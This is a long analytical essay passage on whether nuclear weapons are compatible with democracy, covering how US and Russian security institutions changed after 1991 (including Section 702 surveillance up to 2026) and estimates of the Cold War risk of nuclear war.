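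### Four charges against the bomb

Richard Falk, an international lawyer, argued in a 1986 essay that nuclear weapons make emergency government permanent. Leaders usually take special powers in a crisis and can give them up when it ends, but a nuclear war could start at any moment, so the president's special power never lapses. Falk also worried that governments would suppress dissent to keep their threats believable. Sterre van Buuren draws on both arguments in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) and finds that no nuclear-armed democracy has formally restricted speech for that purpose.

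Daniel Deudney claims that nuclear weapons are despotic under any constitution. In a passage that Doyle quotes, he gives three causes: decisions have to be fast, one person makes them, and the people affected have no say at that moment. But he concedes that this despotism hasn't spread to the rest of government, where leaders still face elections, courts and legislatures. Deterrence did not require mass mobilization, which fits Friedberg's view that the United States stopped well short of a garrison state. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney concludes that liberty now needs a world government built on mutual restraint. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing the book, complains that it does not explain how to create one without violence or too rigid a hierarchy.

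In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills blamed the bomb for the power of the modern presidency in general, arguing that it had turned the government into a national security state and made Congress serve the president. Perkovich finds this exaggerated. He thinks the memory of Pearl Harbor and the contest with the Soviet Union might have concentrated power anyway, and he doubts that excessive secrecy would end if the weapons disappeared. The Korean War supports his view. Truman sent troops in 1950 without asking Congress to authorize it, although he faced no missile attack that required an immediate decision.

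Elaine Scarry, a Harvard literary scholar, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons violate the US Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry sees the population as a second check, because a government could not fight without willing soldiers. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number.

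Scarry notes that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the bomb. This is weak evidence for her argument, because Korea and Vietnam were conventional wars that left time for a vote, and other countries also largely stopped declaring war after 1945. Her argument is stronger against a nuclear first strike, since a president would usually have time to ask Congress. Van Buuren cites a 1985 American estimate that the government would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Scarry also gives little credit to official arms control efforts, according to *Bomb Control* in Issues in Science and Technology.

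### What the weapons impose and what governments chose

Van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, separates limits on democracy that follow from the weapons themselves from limits that follow from a chosen strategy. She defines democracy as citizens' control over decisions, whatever they decide, and describes three modes of control:

- **Representative:** citizens elect leaders, know enough to choose between them, and can remove them.
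- **Pluralist:** organizations such as parties, unions and campaign groups compete to influence decisions.
- **Participatory:** citizens take part directly, for example through referendums and citizens' assemblies.

At least one of these has to give citizens meaningful power. She assumes for the sake of argument that deterrence works, since a democracy that believed it didn't would be better off without the weapons.

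Nuclear monarchy, in which one person decides whether to launch, excludes pluralist and participatory control. Van Buuren considers it necessary only if a country must be able to retaliate, must do so quickly, and has no other way to do it. A large country might limit the damage by quickly destroying weapons that the enemy has not yet fired, but a small one would have little left to save. According to a 1954 estimate, ten large hydrogen bombs could effectively destroy Britain.

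Deterrence may not need speed either. Submarines can survive an attack and fire back days or weeks later, and India plans on delayed retaliation. But the government may not survive, which Van Buuren sees as creating a paradox. Democracies want an elected leader to give the order, so the leader has to give it before the capital is destroyed, which leaves no time for anyone else to take part.

Leaders could avoid a hurried decision about retaliation by delegating it in advance. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if an attack has destroyed the government. Van Buuren objects to the secrecy of these orders and thinks a democracy could delegate openly. But an enemy who knew that the letters ruled out retaliation would have less to fear.

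Her analysis suggests that nuclear monarchy became less necessary over time. In the 1950s American bombers sat at known bases, and a president who waited might have lost them. From 1960 the United States also had missile submarines that an enemy could not reliably find, so it could have planned to retaliate later. It kept the option of firing its silo-based missiles on warning of an attack, partly because they were vulnerable. A slower plan would still have needed someone with authority to survive and give the order.

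The need to make threats believable also limits democratic control. Suppose most voters want the weapons to deter an attack but never want them used. If they say so openly, they weaken the threat. A candidate who agrees with them must sound exactly like one who would launch, so voters can't tell the two apart and can't control the decision through their representatives either.

Governments could avoid this by relying on existential deterrence, the theory that the mere existence of the weapons is enough to deter an enemy. But nobody can show that it is enough, because when deterrence works, no attack happens. With so much at stake, governments tend to assume that they need to do more.

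Secrecy makes it hard to judge leaders afterward. Van Buuren cites an average of 57 years for American nuclear documents to become public. She thinks governments could disclose the costs, accidents and history of their arsenals while protecting technical details.

Other limits on democratic control would remain under any strategy. A large nuclear war could kill the voters and destroy the courts and legislatures that would hold a leader responsible. It could also be over before citizens had time to withdraw their consent. In a conventional war people can dodge the draft or stop working in the factories, but a nuclear war needs so few people that refusal by the rest would make no difference.

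The weapons also threaten foreigners who have no vote. Van Buuren calculates in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that if every American and Russian voted on a nuclear war, only about 6 percent of humanity would have a say. Even allies have little control. In the 1980s the United States secretly replaced nuclear weapons stored in the Netherlands, despite the largest protests in Dutch history.

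The argument about foreigners also applies to other harms, such as conventional wars and carbon emissions, that affect people who can't vote in the country responsible. The argument from destruction is more specific to nuclear weapons, because voters can usually remove a government that loses a conventional war, and several occupied countries later became democracies again. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, but only for decisions about the weapons themselves. She says nuclear-armed states can still govern other matters democratically.

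### The president as delegate

The simplest reply to all these critics is that the president acts as the voters' delegate, because they elect him and can vote him out. This is a good reason to give the decision to a president instead of a general. It is a weaker reason to think that voters have consented to any particular use of the weapons, because they may not know what they are delegating, or to whom.

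Voters in the 1964 election chose between Barry Goldwater and Lyndon Johnson on a false premise. Goldwater had suggested giving NATO's commander more authority over battlefield nuclear weapons, and his opponents called him reckless. Johnson told an audience in Seattle that control rested solely with the president, but secret orders delegating authority to commanders were in force at the time.

Voters also can't punish what they never learn about. Scarry told Harvard Magazine of nine occasions when presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war, and said the public knew about only one at the time. It learned of the others 30 to 40 years later, when most of the presidents involved were dead.

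### Protest and the power of the purse

The strongest evidence that citizens can influence nuclear policy comes from protest movements. Kennette Benedict, a former director of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes two in a 2019 essay. In the early 1960s, parents learned that radioactive strontium from nuclear tests was getting into their children's teeth, and Women Strike for Peace, a network of some 50,000 women, campaigned against testing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963.

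In the 1980s the nuclear freeze movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Almost a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and surveys found that 71 percent of Americans favored a freeze. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

The resolution was not binding, the Senate rejected a freeze that October, and new American missiles arrived in Europe the next month. Benedict, who writes as an advocate, credits the protests with helping to end the Cold War, but their effect is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's reforms and Soviet economic troubles. The movement probably did make it politically riskier for Reagan to seem uninterested in negotiation. But the INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles that a freeze would have left in place, so the government did not simply adopt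 the movement's policy, and neither movement changed who could order a launch.

Congress has more regular influence because it pays for the arsenal and can refuse to fund weapons. Carter planned to deploy 200 large MX missiles and Reagan 100, but in 1985 Congress limited the number to 50. Van Buuren accepts that budget votes show consent to having an arsenal, and that Congress's choice of weapons affects how a president could use them. But approving a missile is different from approving its use, and governments have greatly understated what their arsenals cost.

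Congress could also claim a say over the first use of nuclear weapons. In 2017 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have required Congress's permission for a nuclear attack, except in retaliation for one. In 2019 Representative Adam Smith and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to commit the United States to never using nuclear weapons first. Neither bill passed.

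The Markey-Lieu bill would not have slowed retaliation, so short missile flight times are not an argument against it. A similar law might have done harm during the Cold War, when NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first to offset the larger Soviet army. Soviet leaders might have doubted that Congress would approve first use, and an open debate could have tempted them to strike before the vote. Van Buuren suggests consulting a small group of discreet legislators or judges instead. This would reduce the risk of warning the enemy and involve a few more people in the decision, but citizens would still learn of it only afterward.

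## Whether the security institutions shrank after 1991

The American president kept sole authority over nuclear weapons after the Cold War, but much else about the national security state changed because the danger that had justified most of it shrank quickly. The Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance, dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. Thousands of warheads remained, but no large army threatened Western Europe any more. The 1990s are therefore the best test of whether security institutions shrink along with the threat.

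### What the ratchet predicts

Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* explains why the security institutions might not have shrunk after 1991. In a war or depression, the public demands that the government act. Officials prefer to hide the cost, so they use orders such as conscription and price controls instead of raising taxes enough to pay for everything. When the crisis ends, government shrinks only partly, because the new agencies have staff and allies, courts have approved the new powers, and people have grown used to them.

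Spending or manpower that returned to its old level or trend would count against Higgs's claim. In a 2014 comment at Econlib about a chart of Swedish government spending, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the wartime crisis had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend, which contradicted Higgs.

Higgs, quoted on the blog Liberty and Responsibility (2013), answers that spending is only one measure. A study must also consider "the government's scope and power", which lack convenient data. He is right, but this makes the thesis hard to refute, since a critic of government can nearly always find some power that survived. A fair test must look at both the numbers and whether particular laws and agencies still exist.

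The people who built the Cold War state expected it to be temporary. According to The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021), American policymakers accepted that a few decades of Cold War would distort civil liberty and democracy. They thought this would do less harm than living permanently under siege by hostile empires.

### The figures since 1989

| Measure | 1989 | 1999 | 2010 | Latest |
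|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense spending, 2025 dollars | $690 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion | $920 billion (2025) |
| Defense share of GDP | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 2.9% (2025) |
| Active-duty troops | 2.13 million | 1.39 million | 1.43 million | 1.35 million (March 2026) |
| Nuclear warheads in the stockpile | 22,217 | 10,685 | 5,066 | 3,748 (2023) |
| Intelligence spending, 2025 dollars | secret | $49 billion (1998) | $115 billion | $109 billion (2024) |
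| People with security clearances | about 4 million (mid-1980s) | about 3 million (mid-1990s) | 4.7 million | 4.2 million (2019) |
| New secrets ("original" classification decisions) | 500,000 | 170,000 | 225,000 | 58,500 (2017) |
| All classification decisions | 7 million | 8 million | 77 million | 49 million (2017) |

The GDP shares come from budget tables in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most of the troop numbers come from History in Pieces' *US Military Personnel 1954-2014* and USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?*. The 2025-dollar figures are approximate and are based on official spending, adjusted with the general price index. The Pentagon's own index also includes military pay, fuel and medical costs, as the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024) explains, so the Pentagon's inflation-adjusted series differs somewhat.

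The US nuclear stockpile shrank the most. It halved in ten years and by 2023 was 83 percent below its 1989 level. By this measure, the United States has reversed most of its Cold War build-up, although it still has far more than the 300 or so warheads it had in 1950.

US troop numbers fell by 35 percent in the 1990s and barely rose during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The 1999 force was slightly smaller than the 1.46 million people in uniform just before the Korean War, though the population had nearly doubled. The Cold War expansion in troop numbers had therefore reversed completely. The force was still much larger than the one of about 330,000 in 1939, but the United States had already outgrown a force of that size during the Second World War.

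How much defense spending shrank after the Cold War depends on the measure. As a share of GDP, it fell almost by half, to below its 1948 level, and it is back at that low level now. In real dollars, it fell by only about 28 percent, remained far above its 1950 level, and later rose well above its 1989 level. The share of GDP measures the burden on the economy, which did not stay at its Cold War level. But real spending pays for the weapons and soldiers an adversary faces, and it provides contractors' income.

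US military spending is also about to rise again. Congress approved over $1 trillion for 2026, and President Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Military Times' *Global military spending surges and reaches record high* (2026). A new build-up would be weak evidence that Cold War institutions have persisted, since other countries are rearming too. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that military spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 percent in 2025.

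Intelligence spending shrank less than defense spending, and of all the budgets it fits Higgs best. The government kept the total secret in 1989, but in 1996 a commission led by former defense secretaries Les Aspin and Harold Brown compared the trends. It found that intelligence spending was 80 percent above its 1980 level in real terms, while defense spending was 4 percent below. By 2010 the intelligence budget had since more than doubled.

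Changes in secrecy are the hardest to judge. An original classification decision makes information secret for the first time. Officials made two-thirds fewer of these in 1999 than in 1989, and fewer still by 2017. Nearly all classification decisions are derivative, meaning that they reuse an existing secret in a new document. The total number of decisions jumped, partly because the oversight office began counting e-mails and other electronic records in 2009. The office stopped publishing the counts after 2017 because it concluded that they were unreliable. The number of clearances is a steadier guide. It fell by perhaps a quarter after the Cold War and then recovered, so officials were creating fewer new secrets while about as many people as before held clearances.

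Higgs's supporters sometimes point to the growth of government as a whole. The Independent Institute, introducing a symposium on his work, counts 1.9 million federal employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. But the population more than doubled, so the federal workforce shrank relative to the country. State and local government is the institute's better example of growth, but it had little to do with the Soviet Union.

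### Why some parts resisted

Warheads had few defenders. The army was glad to be rid of nuclear artillery shells, which tied up guards and would have exploded on allied soil. Presidents could withdraw weapons by order. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium cores for bombs, had already stopped production in 1989 after the FBI raided it over environmental crimes. Troop cuts were also fairly easy, because an all-volunteer force shrinks if it recruits fewer people.

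Some members of Congress defended bases and weapons contracts. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense from 1989 to 1993, tried repeatedly to cancel the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, but members whose districts had work on it kept it funded. To close bases, Congress had to give up its power to protect individual ones. An independent commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases, but the Pentagon estimated that this removed only about a fifth of its facilities, while its forces had shrunk by more than a third.

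Officials also found new missions. In 1993 the Clinton administration decided that the military should be able to fight two regional wars nearly at once, for example against Iraq and North Korea. Both countries were real threats, since Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990 and North Korea was working on a bomb, though critics thought the administration had picked the wars to fit the forces it wanted to keep. The intelligence agencies turned to terrorism, drug traffickers and the spread of nuclear weapons, and they still had to find people spying for Russia. In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had been selling secrets to Moscow since 1985.

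The National Security Act and the Atomic Energy Act have no end dates, so the CIA and the Restricted Data rules continue unless Congress acts to end them. Senator Moynihan introduced bills in 1991 and 1995 to abolish the CIA and give its work to the State Department, but neither passed.

### The Moynihan Commission

Moynihan had more success getting an inquiry into secrecy. Congress created a commission in 1994, and its members, from both parties, issued a unanimous report in March 1997. They described secrecy as a form of government regulation. Ordinary regulations govern what citizens may do, and anyone can read them, but secrecy rules govern what citizens may know without letting them see what is withheld. Officials may lose their jobs for classifying too little but face no penalty for classifying too much.

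Except for atomic information, the classification system rested almost entirely on presidential orders, so the commission wanted a law that would make officials weigh the public's interest in a document against the harm of releasing it. Classification would expire after ten years for most secrets and after thirty for nearly all. The commission also asked for a national center to coordinate declassification.

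Congress never passed the law, but President Obama created the center in 2009. The largest change came from an order that President Clinton signed in 1995, before the commission reported. It made most historical records public automatically after 25 years unless an agency claimed an exemption. Agencies released about 200 million pages in each of the next two years, many times the usual number. In 1998 Congress, worried that nuclear designs were being released by mistake, required agencies to check records again for Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets created in 1946, before releasing them. This slowed the release even of files that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

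### Glennon's double government

The legal scholar Michael Glennon offers a more pessimistic explanation in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He asks why Barack Obama, who campaigned against much of George W. Bush's security policy in 2008, kept a great deal of it as president, including drone strikes, broad surveillance and the Guantánamo prison.

Glennon borrows an idea from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist who thought that Britain's monarchy kept the public's loyalty while the cabinet quietly governed. In Glennon's version, Congress, the courts and the presidency supply legitimacy, while several hundred managers of the military, intelligence and police agencies make most security policy. He calls these managers "Trumanites", after President Truman, who set up the agencies. They need not conspire to hold this power, because they know more than the politicians who supervise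 them, and much of what they know is secret. They also have reason to exaggerate threats, because missing an attack does far more damage to an official's career than a false warning does.

The incentives are real and help explain why intelligence budgets fell so little, but the argument is weaker as an account of who rules. Elected officials cut troops by a third and defense's share of the economy almost in half while the managers were in place. Joe Biden pulled out of Afghanistan in 2021 against his generals' advice. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Jack Goldsmith, a senior Justice Department lawyer under Bush, explains Obama's policies differently. Courts, Congress, journalists and government lawyers had already forced Bush to change his most extreme programs, so Obama inherited versions that were easier to defend. Obama also knew that voters would blame him for the next attack, a democratic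 pressure that would exist without a second government.

### The reaction to September 2001

The 1999 figures show what was left of the Cold War state before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most of the growth between 1999 and 2010 came from the reaction to those attacks, including the wars that followed. Congress also created new bodies, including the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2004. This growth can't be fully separated from the Cold War state, because the government responded largely through agencies it had inherited. Without the NSA, it would have needed years to build the means of watching the world's communications.

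The Patriot Act became law on October 26, 2001, after a Senate vote of 98 to 1. It let the FBI ask the secret surveillance court created in 1978 for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, such as business records. It also let investigators use the court's wiretaps when foreign intelligence was only a "significant purpose" of the case, which made it easier to share the results with prosecutors. Congress set many of the new powers to expire.

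Bush had already gone further in early October, when he secretly authorized the NSA to collect calls and e-mails between the United States and other countries without a court order, though the 1978 law required one for wiretaps inside the country. Telephone companies cooperated, as telegraph companies had in SHAMROCK. The *New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005. In 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits and added Section 702 to the surveillance law, which retroactively legalized the wiretapping, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

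In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret files. One court order showed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly every American's telephone calls, including numbers, times and lengths but not what people said. The government had persuaded the court that all these records were "relevant" to terrorism. A federal oversight board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

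The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended this bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those linked to a particular number or person. The NSA had abandoned this narrower program by 2019, and in March 2020 Congress let the Patriot Act's records power lapse. This program was an exception to the ratchet, although it took a leak to start the rollback.

### Section 702 in 2026

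Section 702 has lasted longer. It lets the government target foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each one. Instead, the surveillance court approves general procedures for up to a year. American internet and telephone companies must help. The agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant.

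The government had about 89,000 targets in 2013. By 2025 it had 349,823, up from 291,824 the year before, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Congress also widened the program when it renewed it in 2024, adding international drug trafficking to the permitted subjects. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the renewal had also vastly expanded the range of companies the government can compel to help.

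By contrast, FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after stricter rules, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The actual fall may be smaller. An unpublished court ruling reportedly criticized agencies for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

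Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it to 2029, but a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 47 to 52 in June (both counts are from Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. This counts against Glennon's theory, because the security agencies badly wanted the renewal and an elected chamber denied it over a political appointment.

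The surveillance didn't stop. The court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that collection had not declined substantially. Once the orders expire, on March 17, 2027 by one estimate, the government will generally need a court order for each target. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

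Supporters say the Section 702 program has saved lives, and the government says it contributes to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. In mid-November Congress was still deciding whether to restore it through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Civil liberties groups want any renewal to require a warrant before agencies search for Americans' messages. The foreign surveillance would continue under that rule, so the 60 percent figure is a poor argument against requiring warrants. Because the program has an end date, Congress must at least debate it every few years, which it has never had to do for the CIA.

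### The KGB and its successors

The Soviet KGB combined foreign spying, counterintelligence, political policing, border troops, secure communications and leaders' bodyguards. It employed around 480,000 people in 1991, nearly half of them border troops. Its chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead the failed coup that August, and Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin then broke up the organization. Foreign intelligence, communications, the border troops and the guards became separate agencies. The domestic service changed its name several times and became the Federal Security Service (FSB) in 1995.

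The KGB's breakup changed its structure more than its staff. In 1992 Galina Starovoitova, a reformist member of parliament, proposed temporarily barring former KGB officers and senior Communist officials from public office, but parliament never adopted the proposal. Most of the KGB's files stayed closed, and courts did not try its officers for past repression. Yeltsin wanted a loyal security service for his struggle with parliament and then for the war in Chechnya, so he had little reason to weaken it further.

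Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, ran the FSB for a year before becoming prime minister in August 1999 and president soon after. In 2003 he gave the FSB the border troops and much of the communications agency, which undid a large part of the 1991 division of the KGB. The FSB can connect directly to Russian telephone and internet networks, and officers don't have to show the network operators a court order. Since January 2026 it has again been allowed to run its own pretrial jails, which it had given up twenty years earlier to meet a commitment to the Council of Europe.

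Former officers also moved into politics. Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White estimated in *Putin's Militocracy* (2003) that people with military or security backgrounds held about 4 percent of top posts under Gorbachev and 25 percent under Putin. Sharon and David Rivera used a wider sample in 2006 and found a smaller share, but it had still risen. They also found a rapid rise in businessmen. Putin's Russia comes closer to Lasswell's garrison state than the United States ever did, although the specialists on violence who rose were mostly secret policemen rather than generals.

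Higgs's mechanism explains little of this, because the KGB did shrink and lose power after 1991, before a new ruler deliberately rebuilt its main successor as a political police force. Nuclear danger doesn't explain the rebuilding either, since Russia's stockpile is now about a tenth the size of the Soviet one at its peak.

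## Whether the security costs were a reasonable price for avoiding nuclear war

The absence of a nuclear war does not show that the security institutions prevented one. If war was unlikely anyway, Americans and Soviets gave up a great deal for very little, but even heavy sacrifices may have been justified if war was likely and the institutions made it much less so.

### Why the Cold War stayed cold

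In a 1986 article, "The Long Peace", Gaddis asked why the two superpowers had gone four decades without fighting each other. He credited, among other things, a simple balance between two great powers, economies that barely depended on each other, satellites that made surprise attacks harder, and unwritten rules such as leaving the other side's allies alone. Nuclear weapons also mattered, because leaders could see in advance how a war would end, which leaders in 1914 could not do. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he listed the period's "protracted and devastating limited wars" and asked whether he was stretching the term "peace". The wars in Korea and Vietnam alone killed millions of people.

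The length of the peace is weak evidence of what caused it. Europe's great powers also avoided fighting each other from 1871 to 1914, before nuclear weapons existed, and then fought the First World War.

*The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller 1988) argues that another world war was unlikely with or without the bomb. Leaders on both sides remembered the last one, which had killed some 50 million people. The United States and the Soviet Union had won it, and each dominated its own sphere, so neither had a grievance worth another world war. Soviet ideology favored subversion and revolution over outright conquest. Both governments expected a small war between them to grow. Mueller compares the added horror of nuclear weapons to that of jumping from the fiftieth floor instead of the fifth, which makes little difference to someone fairly content with life because they won't jump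 from either.

The main Western fear was that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe. Mueller answers that Moscow could not have stopped the United States from mobilizing as it had after 1941 and wearing the Soviet Union down in a long war. Stalin knew what American factories could produce, since the United States had sent him over 400,000 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots. But the American lead in atomic weapons did not stop him from accepting North Korea's attack in 1950. Mueller thinks the American troops rushed to Korea taught Moscow not to try anything similar again.

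Japan is an awkward case for this argument. Its leaders knew in 1941 that the United States could outproduce them, but attacked anyway, hoping that early victories would break American morale. Mueller can reply that Japan wanted an empire while the Soviet Union already had one. But then his argument depends mostly on the Soviet Union being content with what it had, and American officials could not be sure that it was. The political scientist Robert Jervis, replying in the same issue of the journal, pointed out that a country can win a conventional war and come out ahead, whereas a nuclear war would quickly ruin both sides.

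Mueller does allow that nuclear weapons would probably have made a major war less likely if a reckless leader had taken power or a huge crisis had broken out in Central Europe. He calls this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". People do buy insurance against unlikely calamities, so his argument leaves open whether the security costs were reasonable.

Mueller's comparison is also with a world in which nobody has the bomb, which was not an option for the United States after 1949. It could only choose how elaborate its institutions for living with a Soviet bomb should be. Mueller's argument bears on that choice indirectly, by supporting Friedberg's concession that a much smaller military might have been enough.

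Gaddis and Mueller try to explain why leaders were cautious, but Pelopidas doubts that caution explains the whole record. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten governments into restraint, and warns that overconfidence in controlling the weapons is dangerous. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, adds that a "survivability bias" leads scholars to neglect the catastrophes that could have happened. On this view, luck is whatever prevented an explosion when nobody was in control.

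### A submarine and a satellite

On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. That night the submarine surfaced to charge its batteries. National Security Archive (2022) published a translation of a 1997 talk by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was on board. He described searchlights, cannon fire around the boat, and planes flying 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower.

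The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Other officers said he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

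The evidence for this has gaps. Arkhipov was the only witness from the tower at the 1997 conference, and he didn't mention the captain's order or his own part in stopping it. The officers who reported the order did not see the exchange on the tower, and one of them, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. Popular versions in which three officers vote on whether to fire go well beyond this account. Still, several people who served in the operation agree on the main point.

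Deterrence could do little on B-59 that night, because fear of starting a war does not restrain a captain who thinks it has already started. Arkhipov's judgment and a crowded stairway held him back. Firing a nuclear torpedo might not have led to a full nuclear war, but Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack on his navy.

The false alarm of September 26, 1983, is better documented. The Soviet Union had put its new warning satellites into service in late 1982, before the system was fully ready. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes how a satellite reported one missile launch from Montana and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control center near Moscow, had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He decided it was not, partly because he had been briefed to expect a massive attack and partly because ground radars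 detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite's reports. American warning systems also produced false alarms. In November 1979 a training program made a simulated Soviet attack appear on warning screens, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet forces, disputes the common claim that Petrov saved the world. He argues in Russian Nuclear Forces (2022) that it wrongly assumes the Soviet Union planned, as the United States did, to launch as soon as it detected an attack. He says Moscow built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. But Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied Soviet command, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated on Petrov's word. If Podvig is right, the incident was much less dangerous than it looks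 because the Soviet Union had chosen a war plan that the United States could also have chosen.

### How likely was a nuclear war?

Mueller writes in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Foreign Affairs, 2018): "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." But surviving the Cold War would have taken extraordinary luck only if the risk had been very high. At 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through 45 years without a nuclear war is under 1 percent. At 5 percent a year it is about 10 percent, and at 1 percent it is 64 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but it does little to show whether the risk was 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

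Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for cryptography, tried to estimate the risk in a 2008 article using probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers use for nuclear reactors and space systems. Engineers break a disaster into a chain of failures, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. Hellman applied this to crises like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 percent a year, and assumed that one in three would become a crisis. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and used the same range for the chance that this leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives an annual risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent.

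Hellman's result covers only one route to nuclear war, so the total risk should be higher. The last two probabilities are guesses, and they account for the entire range. He admits that the method fits deterrence less well than machinery, because a crisis can be more or less serious, while a cooling pump usually either works or fails.

In another study, from 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the annual chance that a false alarm would start a war between the United States and Russia. They combined how often serious alarms occur with the chance that leaders would mistake one for an attack. Their central estimate was near 1 percent, with a range from well under 0.1 percent to several percent.

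Participants sometimes put the risk much higher. Kennedy later said the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war over Cuba had seemed to him "between one out of three and even". If one in three is right and the war would have become nuclear, that crisis alone carried as much risk as 45 years at 0.9 percent a year. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and none happened. That doesn't refute a 20 percent forecast, but it gives no reason to think experts underestimate the danger.

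Bennett suggests that a fuller list of close calls could set a lower bound on the risk, since some cases must be classified. But Chatham House (2022) notes a great deal of debate about which incidents were near misses at all. Even with a complete list, we would have to estimate how likely each incident was to lead to nuclear war, and for Petrov's alarm a reasonable person could think that chance was almost zero or worryingly high.

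All these figures describe the risk with the security institutions in place. Nobody has measured what the risk would have been without them, and judging whether the institutions were justified requires both numbers.

### Costs in money and lives

The fullest count of what the United States spent on nuclear weapons is *Atomic Audit*, which Stephen Schwartz and colleagues published at the Brookings Institution in 1998. They found that the weapons cost about $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. That is around 29 percent of all American military spending in the period, and very roughly 2 to 3 percent of national output in a typical Cold War year. More than half went on deploying the weapons, mainly on the bombers, missiles and submarines that carried them, and only about 7 percent went on building the warheads. Future dismantling and cleanup would bring the total to about $5.8 trillion.

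Estimates of how many people nuclear testing killed vary enormously. Countries carried out more than 500 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1980, and the fallout spread around the world. In 1991 a commission of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated that this fallout would cause 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000 and about 2.4 million eventually. It multiplied humanity's total radiation dose by the risk of cancer per unit of dose. The second number is so much larger because fallout includes carbon-14, which gives people tiny doses for thousands of years.

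At Sakharov's figure of 10,000 deaths per megaton, tests that totaled about 440 megatons would cause over 4 million deaths. All such totals are based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, even at very small doses. If very small doses do less harm than that, the totals are too high.

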